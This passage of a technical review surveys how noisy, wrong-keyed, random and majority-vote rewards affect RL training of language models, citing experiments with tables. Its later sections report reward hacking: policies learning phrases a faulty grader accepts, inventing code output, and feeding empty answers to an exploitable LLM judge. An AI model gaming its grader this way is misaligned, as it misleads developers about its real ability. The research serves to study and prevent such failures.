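Plesner and colleagues also compared four ways of flipping 10% of the test results. A flip could cover all the results in a group, the results of one test across every rollout in the group, all the results for one rollout, or a single result. They ran all four on Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, which come from different developers. Each table cell gives the best score followed by the final score.

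| What one flip covers | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.900, 0.884 | 0.905, 0.884 |
| Every test, whole group | 0.891, 0.883 | 0.900, 0.895 |
| One test, whole group | 0.893, 0.881 | 0.891, 0.869 |
| Every test, one rollout | 0.864, 0.863 | 0.866, 0.835 |
| One test, one rollout | 0.854, 0.852 | 0.875, 0.864 |

Flipping rewards for a whole group lowered the best score by 0.5 to 1.4 points, while flipping them for individual rollouts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the sizes of these drops are uncertain, but individual flips lowered the score more in both models.

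The difference between flipping verdicts separately and flipping whole groups comes from the random variation that the flips add, because the average signal is nearly the same in both cases. In the group of eight with two right answers, flipping each verdict separately with a probability of 10% shrinks the expected advantages to about 78% of the clean ones, compared with 80% for whole-group flips.

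Flipping the rewards of whole groups at a 10% rate leaves 90% of groups unchanged. In the other 10%, wrong answers get higher rewards than right ones, but all the right answers in a group still get the same advantage. Flipping each rollout's reward independently at the same rate affects about 81% of groups of 16, and in those groups some right answers become more likely while others become less likely.

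The two kinds of flip differ most in groups where every program is correct. Flipping the whole group has no effect, but flipping one reward in a group of 16 gives that correct program an advantage of −3.87. All-correct groups become common as the model improves, so individual flips do the most damage late in training.

Dividing by σ also explains why flipping a single test is no milder than flipping all three. In a group of 16 correct programs, one flipped test lowers one program's reward from 1 to 2/3. Because the other 15 rewards are equal, dividing by σ gives that program an advantage of −3.87, the same as when all three flip. And if each test result independently has a 10% chance of being flipped, 27% of rollouts have at least one wrong result, compared with 10% when the three flip together.

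Lv and colleagues expected the opposite and did not test flips of individual outputs, because they thought these would only slow convergence. The programming runs are too short to show whether longer training would make up the loss, but within a fixed budget individual flips clearly do more harm under GRPO.

PPO differs from GRPO here because its critic has no information about which questions are flipped. Suppose the model always answers a question correctly and 40% of questions are flipped. A well-trained critic predicts a reward of 0.6, so the answers get an advantage of +0.4 when the question is not flipped and −0.6 when it is. GRPO would give an advantage of zero in both cases. Whole-question flips therefore add more noise under PPO, so the result at 40% is more impressive than the same result would be under GRPO.

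### Two graders with the same J and different results

In another 25 settings, Plesner and colleagues tried to vary false positives and false negatives separately. For each group, they decided at random whether to fail every test that should pass and, independently, whether to pass every test that should fail. Doing both reverses the group's rewards, while doing only one makes all the rewards equal, so the group adds nothing to training.

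They later showed that this design cannot separate the effects of false positives and false negatives. Apart from the format penalty, an FPR of 40% with an FNR of 5% produces exactly the same mix of intact, reversed and erased groups as an FPR of 5% with an FNR of 40%. Setting both rates to 50% reverses a quarter of the groups and erases half. J is then zero, as it is when half the groups are flipped outright, but the best score was 0.781, compared with an average of 0.599 for the outright flips. This result rests on a single random seed, but it suggests that a grader that sometimes makes a group uninformative does less harm than one that sometimes reverses it, even when J is the same.

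### How far real checkers' errors cluster

Whole-group flips and individual flips are the two extremes. The correlation between the errors on two rollouts in the same group is 1 when errors always affect the whole group and 0 when they affect each rollout independently. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, estimated this correlation for rule-based mathematics checkers, using 24,998 groups of eight answers from Qwen2.5-1.5B. The estimate was 0.53 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.56), about halfway between the extremes.

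Xin converts this into an effective sample size, a measure from survey statistics. For estimating the checker's error rate, eight verdicts with a correlation of 0.53 give as much information as 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53), or 1.7, independent ones. A partial run with a 7B model gave a higher correlation of 0.66.

The average conceals large differences between kinds of answer:

- For answers with a unit or a percent sign, the correlation was about zero.
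- For fractions it was 0.47.
- For general symbolic expressions it was 0.59.
- For intervals and square roots it was between 0.66 and 0.69.

This is likely because all eight answers to a problem tend to take the same form, so a checker that cannot parse an interval in one answer fails on the others too. Xin did not separate this from the effect of difficulty, which makes errors cluster by problem even when errors on individual answers are otherwise independent.

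Clustered errors of this kind differ from the flips in the programming experiment, which reversed the rewards in a group. A checker that cannot read intervals rejects both the right and the wrong answers, so every reward in the group is 0 and the group adds nothing to the update. This does about as little harm to a single update as an error can. It does more harm over a whole run, because the checker fails on the same problem every time, whereas random flips change from one pass to the next, and the model may never learn anything from that problem.

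### False positives and false negatives injected separately

*The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of error more cleanly. The paper is mainly about VEPO, a variant of GRPO that encourages variety among accepted answers, but an appendix reports training with injected errors. The policy was a 1.5B model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. It trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight sampled answers per problem, clipping and no KL penalty. Each score is the average accuracy on six mathematics tests, averaged over three runs.

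| Injected error | J | GRPO | VEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 48.4 | 50.6 |
| 5% of right answers rejected | 0.95 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| 10% of right answers rejected | 0.9 | 47.8 | 49.9 |
| 5% of wrong answers accepted | 0.95 | 47.6 | 49.6 |
| 10% of wrong answers accepted | 0.9 | 46.8 | 48.8 |

At the same J, false positives reduced performance more than twice as much as false negatives did (1.6 points compared with 0.6 under GRPO at the 10% rate). The standard deviation between clean GRPO runs was 0.46 points, so the drop from false negatives is hard to distinguish from chance, but the drop from false positives is probably real. The pattern was the same under VEPO.

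This is partly because the model gave more wrong answers than right ones. In the clean VEPO run, the checker accepted 29% of rollouts in the first third of training and 45% in the last. Early on, an FPR of 10% corrupts about 7% of all verdicts, and an FNR of 10% corrupts about 3%. Wrong answers were an even larger majority in the programming runs of Rad and colleagues, where false positives also did more harm at the same J. Neither experiment shows what would happen with a policy that is usually right. False negatives would then corrupt more of the verdicts and might do more harm than false positives.

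### Why some studies report much larger losses

Losses in points are hard to compare because the clean runs gained between 8 and 71 points. The next table shows how much of the clean gain each noisy run kept.

| Experiment | J | Clean gain | Noisy gain | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues, 40% of questions flipped | 0.2 | 71.0 | 67.2 | 95% |
| Plesner and colleagues, 30% of groups flipped | 0.4 | 40.3 | 38.3 | 95% |
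| Plesner and colleagues, 40% of groups flipped | 0.2 | 40.3 | 31.9 | 79% |
| Rad and colleagues, 20% FPR and 10% FNR | 0.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 | 73% |
| Rad and colleagues, 70% FNR only | 0.3 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 40% |
| Rad and colleagues, 70% FPR only | 0.3 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 23% |

The runs of Rad and colleagues kept less of their gain at J = 0.7 than the other two experiments did at J = 0.4 or even 0.2. Individual flips explain some of this, but the nature of the gain probably explains more. In the first two experiments, much of the improvement came from habits that help on every problem, such as reasoning step by step or finishing with an answer in the right format. Every group in every batch carries evidence for these habits, so a model can learn them despite a lot of noise. Learning to solve harder problems depends on rarer evidence from particular groups, and a noisy run may not collect enough of it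 before training ends. Results for a model that already has the good habits should therefore be closer to those of Rad and colleagues.

Flipping rewards individually probably also contributed to the much larger losses in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, along with the KL penalty, the missing clipping and the fixed number of passes already discussed. The experiments in which Qwen models lost little all had the KL penalty switched off.

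The effect of model family is the hardest to predict. Llama-3.1-8B failed at 30% flips in mathematics, but in the programming experiment its best scores under noise ranged from 0.643 to 0.678, compared with 0.658 without noise. Each noisy setting had only one run. Even without noise, the model's score fell from 0.658 to 0.505 by the end of training. The model is therefore unstable under GRPO even when grading is correct, and a collapse under noise may result as much from the training recipe as from the noise.

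A model's tolerance also varies by task. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers in the key with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, a harsher change than a random flip. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers replaced, but deteriorated on graph problems once half were wrong. Llama deteriorated at that level in mathematics and science too. Strong prior ability in the subject seems to matter more than the model family, which fits Lv and colleagues' explanation of their own results.

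## Wrong answer keys, and gains from random rewards

Flipping rewards at random is convenient for experiments, but many real errors come from a wrong answer key. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) consider these errors harder to fix than those from a faulty checker, because engineers can often repair the checker, but wrong labels remain in large datasets.

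A wrong answer key does less damage to a group of rollouts than flipped rewards do. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12, and the policy's eight rollouts give 12 twice, 15 three times, and 7, 9 and 20 once each.

| Grading | Correct verdicts | J | Advantage of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key lists 12 | 8 of 8 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Key lists 400 | 6 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Key lists 15 | 3 of 8 | −0.5 | −0.77 |
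| Key lists 12, all rewards flipped | 0 of 8 | −1 | −1.73 |

If the key lists 400, every rollout gets a reward of 0 and the group adds nothing to the update. If the key lists 15, training reinforces the three rollouts that gave that answer, but still correctly discourages 7, 9 and 20.

A wrong key rejects every right answer, so the FNR on that problem is 100%, and J is minus the share of wrong answers that match the key. J reaches −1 only if every wrong answer matches it. J averages 0.2 if 40% of problems have flipped rewards, but 0.56 if 40% have wrong keys and one in ten wrong answers matches the key.

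### Labels the policy can and cannot produce

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label active if the policy can produce it and inactive if it cannot. Formally, a label is inactive only if the policy gives it a probability of exactly zero, which language models almost never do. In practice, the label matters only if it appears among the sampled rollouts, so an inactive label can become active as the policy changes.

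Inactive labels rarely reward wrong answers, but they waste problems. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems after replacing some of the answer keys with strings that the model was unlikely to output. The untrained model averaged 24.8 on six mathematics tests. After training, it averaged 44.5 with 10% of the keys replaced, 38.7 with 30% and 36.1 with 50%. At 50%, the model had only 400 problems to learn from. A developer with more problems than the model needs would probably lose less.

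Active labels are harder to inject, because nobody knows in advance which wrong answers the model will give. Even if the model gives the wrong answer chosen for each problem half the time, eight rollouts on each of 400 problems will include all 400 chosen answers only about 21% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the keys during training with wrong answers the model had just given.

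### The coin-toss result

Random rewards can raise test scores, even though a coin toss has a J of zero and so should teach the model nothing. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO with random rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct.

They also tried other false rewards. One used the model's own wrong answers as the answer key and, according to Zhu and Kang, raised the score by up to 24 points. Another rewarded any response that put its final answer in a box, whatever the answer was.

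These rewards often did nothing for Llama 3 or OLMo 2, another open model family. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend testing any new training method on several model families, with a false reward as a control.

Random rewards gave 74% of the gain from correct rewards. So if training with a noisy grader gives three quarters of the gain from correct rewards on this model and this test, the grader's scores may have contributed nothing. Researchers still disagree about where the gain from random rewards comes from.

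### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which tends to pull a token's probability back once it has moved more than about 20% from its value at the start of the step.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, use an example to show why clipping favours likely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.5 can leave the range by falling below 0.4 or rising above 0.6, so the corrections roughly balance. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to rise above 1.02 to leave at the top, which is impossible, so it can only leave at the bottom, where clipping pushes it back up. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become more likely.

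Qwen2.5-Math models tend to write their solutions as Python code, which they do not run. Under false rewards, the share of solutions written as code rose from 65% to over 90%. These models are right more often when they write code, so their scores improve even if they learn nothing new. A model without this habit would gain nothing, which could explain the results for Llama and OLMo.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same model on random rewards with and without clipping. Clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. The score often still rose without clipping, and sometimes fell with it. This is strong evidence that the gain does not depend on clipping.

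They also calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This is less convincing, because the sign of the larger part is random and the smaller part could be a consistent bias. If it is, averaging over about 300 rollouts (17 squared) would make the two equal.

Entropy, the usual measure of how varied a model's outputs are, fell with clipping and rose without it. Scores improved in some runs of each kind, so a change in entropy does not explain the gain either.

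### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had seen MATH-500 during pre-training, so they gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue it.

| Given 60% of each problem | Rest reproduced exactly | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
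| Llama-3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The test used a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which is newer than the Qwen model. The first row is hard to explain without memorisation. If the model has already memorised the answers, training may only need to make it more likely to recall them.

Wu and colleagues then built a test that no model could have seen, using randomly generated arithmetic expressions. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 expressions with five calculation steps and 700 with ten. Since the answers were long decimals, the correct reward depended on how close the model's answer was. Training with the correct reward steadily raised performance past the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the five-step problems, and these gains mostly disappeared on the ten-step ones. Performance collapsed when the correct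 rewards were inverted.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the MATH-500 gains and that mathematical ability does not. The first claim is better supported than the second. Long decimal arithmetic is not only newer to the model than competition mathematics but also a different kind of task, and Qwen may have no habit that helps with it. They also report typical token probabilities of around 0.5 on the ten-step problems, and at that level clipping would not favour existing habits. A better test would use new problems of the same kind and difficulty as MATH-500. Gupta and Joshi report that the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition whose problems are also harder.

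Part of the gain also comes from the prompt format. Qwen's base models do much worse when the question comes in a chat template, the fixed markers that separate a user's message from the reply. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement only brought it back to the score it already had without the template.

### Stronger models

Chen and colleagues propose instead that random rewards help models that already do well on the problems they train on. In a run with random rewards and no clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before training became unstable and the score fell sharply. The larger QwQ-32B also improved, but the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B made little progress when trained on harder competition problems.

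These results show that the effect also occurs outside Qwen2.5-Math. They don't rule out contamination, because the paper reports that both the distilled model's base and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500.

The theory that Chen and colleagues offer has a larger gap. They start from the total above-average reward that a perfect grader would give to the right answers in a group, before division by σ, and define "damage" as the amount of it that random rewards fail to deliver. With n right answers out of G, the average damage is

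n(G − n) / G

The average damage is n(G − n) / G, which is also the total that a perfect grader would give the right answers. On average, random rewards therefore remove the entire signal, however strong the model is. In a group of 16, the damage is 4 when eight answers are right and 1.75 when either fourteen or two are right. The lower figure at fourteen doesn't show that random rewards hurt strong models less, because the signal is smaller by the same amount. The formula can explain why training fluctuates less for a model that is nearly always right, but not why such a model improves.

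The gain from random rewards may not be reliable. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues (2025) in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes made the model worse.

The explanations can overlap, since a memorised solution is also a high-probability output. Wu and colleagues combine the two. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. But in all three explanations, the improvement comes from something the model already had, and the reward supplies no information about which answers are right.

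### Right answers inside a wrong key

A further problem with the result for wrong keys is that some of the answers in the key were right. Shao and colleagues built the key from the model's answers that had been marked wrong, but Zhu and Kang checked 20 randomly chosen entries and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent form.

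They then cleaned the dataset in four steps:

1. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, with the original key as a guide.
2. A rule-based checker compared the supposedly wrong answer with this list.
3. GPT-5 looked for equivalent answers that the checker had missed.
4. The researchers read 100 random cases, added the judge's mistakes to its instructions and ran it again. In the final sample of 100, they found no mistakes.

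This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. The first sample fits poorly with that figure, because if 16.4% of the entries were right, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more right ones only about 1% of the time. Some right answers may have remained after the cleaning, although the last check makes a large number unlikely.

Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the cleaned data. With every key wrong, the model scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than with correct keys, 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another competition. Averaged over five tests, the gap grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. With half the keys wrong, five modified versions of GRPO did about as badly as ordinary GRPO, scoring 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO trained with correct keys.

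Zhu and Kang conclude that the earlier claims of robustness are invalid. That conclusion is too strong, for three reasons. First, the model trained on entirely wrong keys still had higher first-attempt accuracy than the untrained model, and did about as well as one rewarded only for boxing its answer, so a false reward still produced a gain. Second, mislabelled answers cannot explain the 21.4-point gain from random rewards, because those rewards don't use an answer key. Third, Zhu and Kang used a learning rate ten times the one that Chen and colleagues took from Shao and colleagues, which makes it hard to compare the losses before and after cleaning.

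Their losses may also be compatible with the finding that Qwen models kept their mathematics gains when up to 70% of the answer key was replaced in a similar way. If much of the gain comes from learning the answer format, a model can keep most of the gain and still score several points below one trained on the correct key.

An answer key made of the model's own mistakes rewards the model especially often. The key covered problems the model had got wrong, so on many of them it gave the key's wrong answer more often than the right one. The average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong keys than with correct ones, even though the model learned less. Its answers also became shorter and less varied. When given several attempts at each problem, it was up to 6.1 points less likely than the untrained model to get at least one right.

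Zhu and Kang also replaced the keys with random integers from 1 to 1,000. The trained model finished 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained one, even though the policy should rarely produce such a label. One possible reason is that the few rewards all come from accidental matches. A single match in a group of 16 gets an advantage of +3.87, and all these matches have in common is that the answer was a whole number in the right range.

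Mistakes people make when writing answer keys also reduce accuracy. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that asks models to translate questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. They corrected the errors and trained five models on both the original and corrected versions. The models trained on the original labels scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a corrected test. This may be the most relevant figure for developers, because the errors were accidental and the models ranged from 32 to 685 billion parameters.

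### The policy's majority answer as a key

Some methods need no answer key. They take the most frequent answer in the group as the label and reward every rollout that agrees with it. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which only 37% of these labels were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

The two figures differ because a wrong majority is often small. Suppose that in a group of 16 rollouts, three share a wrong answer, one is right, and the other twelve each give a different wrong answer. The grader wrongly accepts three and wrongly rejects one, so 12 of its 16 verdicts (75%) are correct. But the FNR is 100%, as it is with any wrong key, and the FPR is 3 out of 15, so J is −0.2 and the reward favours wrong answers on this problem.

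High raw accuracy therefore can't explain why majority voting so often works. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) looked for the explanation in the whole batch. All problems update the same parameters, and at practical batch sizes less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to a problem comes from that problem's own rollouts, with the rest coming from the other problems. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. They estimate that the batch update still made right answers more likely on 82% of these.

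Whether a larger batch reduces the effect of wrong labels depends on whether the errors on different problems push in the same direction. If a share ε of B problems have wrong labels and their effects are unrelated, the total error grows in proportion to √(εB). The correct signal has a component that all problems share, so in large batches it grows in proportion to B. Quadrupling the batch size therefore halves the error relative to the signal. If the errors share a direction, they grow as fast as the signal, and a larger batch doesn't help.

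Wilson and colleagues measured this by computing the update that each kind of reward would produce from the same responses. The table gives the cosine between each update and the one from correct rewards. It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. The figures are estimates for Qwen3-1.7B-Base in the limit of very large batches, so sampling error can take them slightly above 1.

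| Reward | Wrong rewards | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Flips by answer length | 9.7% | 0.77 |
| Flips by answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Flips by answer length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The length rule rejected the longest right answers and accepted the shortest wrong ones. It pushed the model slightly away from the correct direction, even though only 31.4% of the rewards were wrong. Randomly flipping 20.4% of the rewards left the direction unchanged. For majority voting, the cosine was within sampling error of 1 on all five models tested, two of them from the Llama family.

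When Yang and colleagues trained a model with wrong keys, learning one problem helped it with others in the same way. With half the keys wrong, the model's majority answer became right at a similar pace on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and the two groups diverged only later. Their theory predicts this if the share of wrong keys is below a threshold and the model is initially more likely to give the right answer than the wrong one in the key. The threshold is higher when learning one problem helps more with others.

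The method uses this early period to repair the key. After a few passes through the data, it replaces a label with the majority answer if that answer has been growing more frequent and was usually the majority in earlier passes. With inactive labels on half the problems, this raised the average from 36.1 to 44.9. Across all the noise levels tested, it added an average of 3.6 points with inactive labels and 3.9 with active ones. The method cannot repair a wrong label that the policy has already learned, because the majority answer then agrees with the key.

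### What happens in longer runs

Training with majority voting produces a different result from training with correct rewards, even when each update points in nearly the right direction. Wilson and colleagues found that 20 steps of training with majority voting raised Qwen3-4B-Base's single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 points for correct rewards. When they scored the most common of 64 answers, the gains were 2.6 points for majority voting and 9.9 for correct rewards. Majority voting mostly taught the model to give on its first attempt an answer it would already have reached by voting, while correct rewards also changed which answer won the vote.

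Longer runs can fail outright. In one majority-vote run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the model's reward kept rising. In another, rollout accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The study that reported the first run found that every reward derived from the model's own outputs eventually led to collapse on large training sets, within about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. Majority voting did help on small sets of problems, where it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's AIME 2024 score from 12.9% to 40.2%.

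The reward itself makes collapse likely, because a policy can earn more by giving the same wrong answer more consistently as well as by being right more often. In the group of 16, suppose the wrong majority grows from three rollouts to twelve, with one rollout still right. Only 3 of the 16 verdicts are then correct, and J falls from −0.2 to −0.8 because 12 of the 15 wrong answers earn the reward. Wilson and colleagues' 20-step runs are too short to show this collapse, but over nine of those steps the errors were already adding up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

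An outside check can break the loop. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) rewards the majority answer only if software can formally prove it in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. If the software finds no proof, the method penalises the majority answer and divides a small reward among the others. With one attempt at each problem, models trained this way did about as well as models trained on correct answer keys.

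### What a claim of noise tolerance has to show

A model that improves under a noisy reward has not necessarily learned from it. Gupta and Joshi recommend that studies include a random-reward run, and a run that rewards only the answer's format. With these, one can calculate how much of the grader-dependent gain survives the noise:

(noisy gain − random gain) / (clean gain − random gain)

By the figures in *Spurious Rewards*, only 7.7 points of the 29.1-point gain depend on correct grading. A noisy grader that gave a gain of 25 points would appear to keep 86% of the clean gain, but would keep only 47% of the part that depends on correct grading.

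The main experiments with flipped rewards pass this test. Flipping half the rewards makes them random, and models trained this way ended up, on average, either little better than before training or worse. The gains at lower noise rates therefore depended on the grader. The format control is harder to pass, as Lv and colleagues' reward for stock phrases showed.

The test also has to cover more than one model family, because a habit like Qwen's of writing Python without running it can make almost any reward look useful. Llama models are a natural second choice. They gained little from false rewards, so testing on them can show when a result depends on Qwen's training. But some Llama models are unstable even with clean grading.

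Finally, some of the test problems should be newer than the model. Zhu and Kang included AIME 2025 and AMC 2024 for this reason, and found that wrong keys lowered scores on both old and new tests. But new competitions have few problems. AIME 2025 has 30, so a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points, more than twice the average loss Zhu and Kang measured with 10% of the keys wrong.

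## Wrong answers that the grader accepts for a reason the model can learn

A wrong answer key usually rewards a different wrong answer on each problem, so what the policy learns from one problem rarely earns it a false reward on the next. A grader that accepts wrong answers because of their wording does more harm, since the same wording can work on every problem. Each false acceptance makes the next one more likely, so a grader with a very low false positive rate at the start of training can end up accepting nearly every wrong answer.

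### How a 2% error rate grows

Suppose a policy is right 20% of the time and uses a certain phrase in 2% of its right answers and 2% of its wrong ones. The grader accepts every right answer, but also every wrong answer that contains the phrase. Its FPR is 2% and its J is 0.98, so if its errors were random, training would go almost as well as with a perfect grader.

Random errors would largely cancel over many groups, but here every false reward reinforces the same phrase.

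To follow a whole run, let a be the policy's accuracy and q the share of its answers that contain the phrase. Using the phrase raises the chance of a reward from a to 1, a gain of 1 − a. Getting the answer right raises it from q to 1, a gain of 1 − q. Suppose the log-odds of each grow in proportion to its gain, and the phrase is k times as easy to learn as the mathematics. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives

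q = q₀ · (a / a₀)ᵏ

where q₀ and a₀ are the starting values. The table uses k = 4. Wrong answers contain the phrase as often as right ones do, so q is also the FPR.

| True accuracy | FPR | J | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 40% | 32% | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 78% | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 53% | 99% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The run ends in a plateau at about 53% accuracy, although the training log shows an almost perfect score.

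The result depends on whether the policy learns the phrase or the mathematics first. The policy would have reached full accuracy before the phrase took over if the phrase had started in 0.1% of answers instead of 2%, or if it had been only twice as easy to learn as the mathematics. The formula is only an illustration, since it assumes that the phrase has no effect on accuracy and leaves out clipping and random variation in sampling.

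### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues compared random errors with learnable ones on their sums of decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, sampling four answers to each of 64 new problems per step. They added one kind of error at a time to an otherwise perfect checker. The table gives first-attempt accuracy on 500 further problems.

| Grader | Qwen | OLMo |
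|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 points. Grader errors that the model could learn to exploit lowered it by at least 16 points, and one of them destroyed the model's ability to do the task. With the grader that accepted near misses, the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers accepted) rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps. Accuracy levelled off but didn't fall, because getting an approximately right answer still requires mostly correct arithmetic.

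The two keywords had such different effects because they changed the models' answers in different ways. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of an otherwise ordinary solution, while those rewarded for "python" wrote code that they could not run and then made up its output. The pattern was the same in three repeats with different random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter model.

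A grader that initially accepts fewer wrong answers can also do more harm than one that accepts more. Egashira and colleagues changed a grader that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer so that it accepted only those above it, or only those below it. This lowered the initial false positive rate but led to worse results, especially for OLMo. They suggest that the one-sided range taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

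### Which triggers spread

To find out what makes a trigger harmful, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a grader that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. They chose phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. For each phrase they also calculated the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect grader would give to answers containing it. A positive value means that these answers are better than the others in their group. They describe four of the phrases in detail:

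| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The four phrases don't fit Gupta and Joshi's summary of the result, which is that the loss of accuracy follows the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. From top to bottom, the products are +0.033, +0.011, −0.008 and −0.017, while the final reward rises over the first three phrases and then drops to almost nothing. Egashira and colleagues claim only that both factors matter. In their runs, phrases with a positive conditional advantage usually led to a plateau, even when they were rare at first. Phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if they were common and had little effect if they were rare.

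They say "let me verify" was harmless because the intended reward does not reinforce the phrase. This explanation is incomplete, because the faulty grader gave full marks to every answer containing the phrase. The race in the example above may explain the rest. A rare phrase has little effect on the early updates, and if correct solutions without it become the norm first, the phrase no longer gives an answer an advantage over the others in its group.

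For a model to learn to exploit a trigger, doing so must also bring more reward than solving the problem. When the grader accepted only 80% of the wrong answers containing "python", training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models did not exploit the error at all. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity comes from a perfect grader's rewards and does not depend on how often the faulty one errs. A simpler explanation is that made-up output is rewarded at most half the time, while a model that has learned the arithmetic is rewarded more than 80% of the time.

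Some triggers are also hard for a model to learn to produce. When the grader accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range, the false positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and the errors only delayed training. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the planted error triggered by that word had no effect on it.

### A better judge that trained a worse model

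Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without deliberately adding grading errors. Their grader combined a rule-based checker with a 1.5B judge, which they used both in its original form and after fine-tuning it on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts.

The two versions of the combined grader performed almost identically on a fixed set of answers, with 98.6% precision and 96.8% recall using the original judge, and 98.3% precision and 97.3% recall using the fine-tuned one. But the policy's best average score on six tests rose from 55.0 with the checker alone to 57.3 with the original judge added, and only to 55.6 with the fine-tuned judge added.

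Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o regrade answers to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint. With the fine-tuned judge, the training reward rose sharply at about step 450 while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply. The judge was accepting answers that were empty or had no real content, as judges also did in other runs that Gupta and Joshi describe. The score of 55.6 comes from the run's best checkpoint, so it understates the damage.

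The same judge did worse on other data. On a harder set of mathematics problems, the policy scored 55.5 with it and 58.7 with the checker alone. On science questions, the policy scored 35.9 with the judge, slightly below the untrained model's 36.4, and 41.4 with the checker alone. But fine-tuning doesn't always make a judge exploitable. The policy scored 60.6 on the harder mathematics and 45.0 on the science questions with a judge that another team had fine-tuned.

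A third judge, which gives its verdict without writing its reasoning first, was not exploited either. Its average reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training. Huang and colleagues recommend judges of this type because they write no reasoning that an answer could distort. The evidence from training is thin because they trained with only one such judge, which was twice the size of the exploited one and had different training data.

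The original judge was also vulnerable. When Huang and colleagues tested it on deliberately worthless answers, it often accepted them. They suspect the policy was too weak to discover this flaw.

### Rubric judges that give credit too easily

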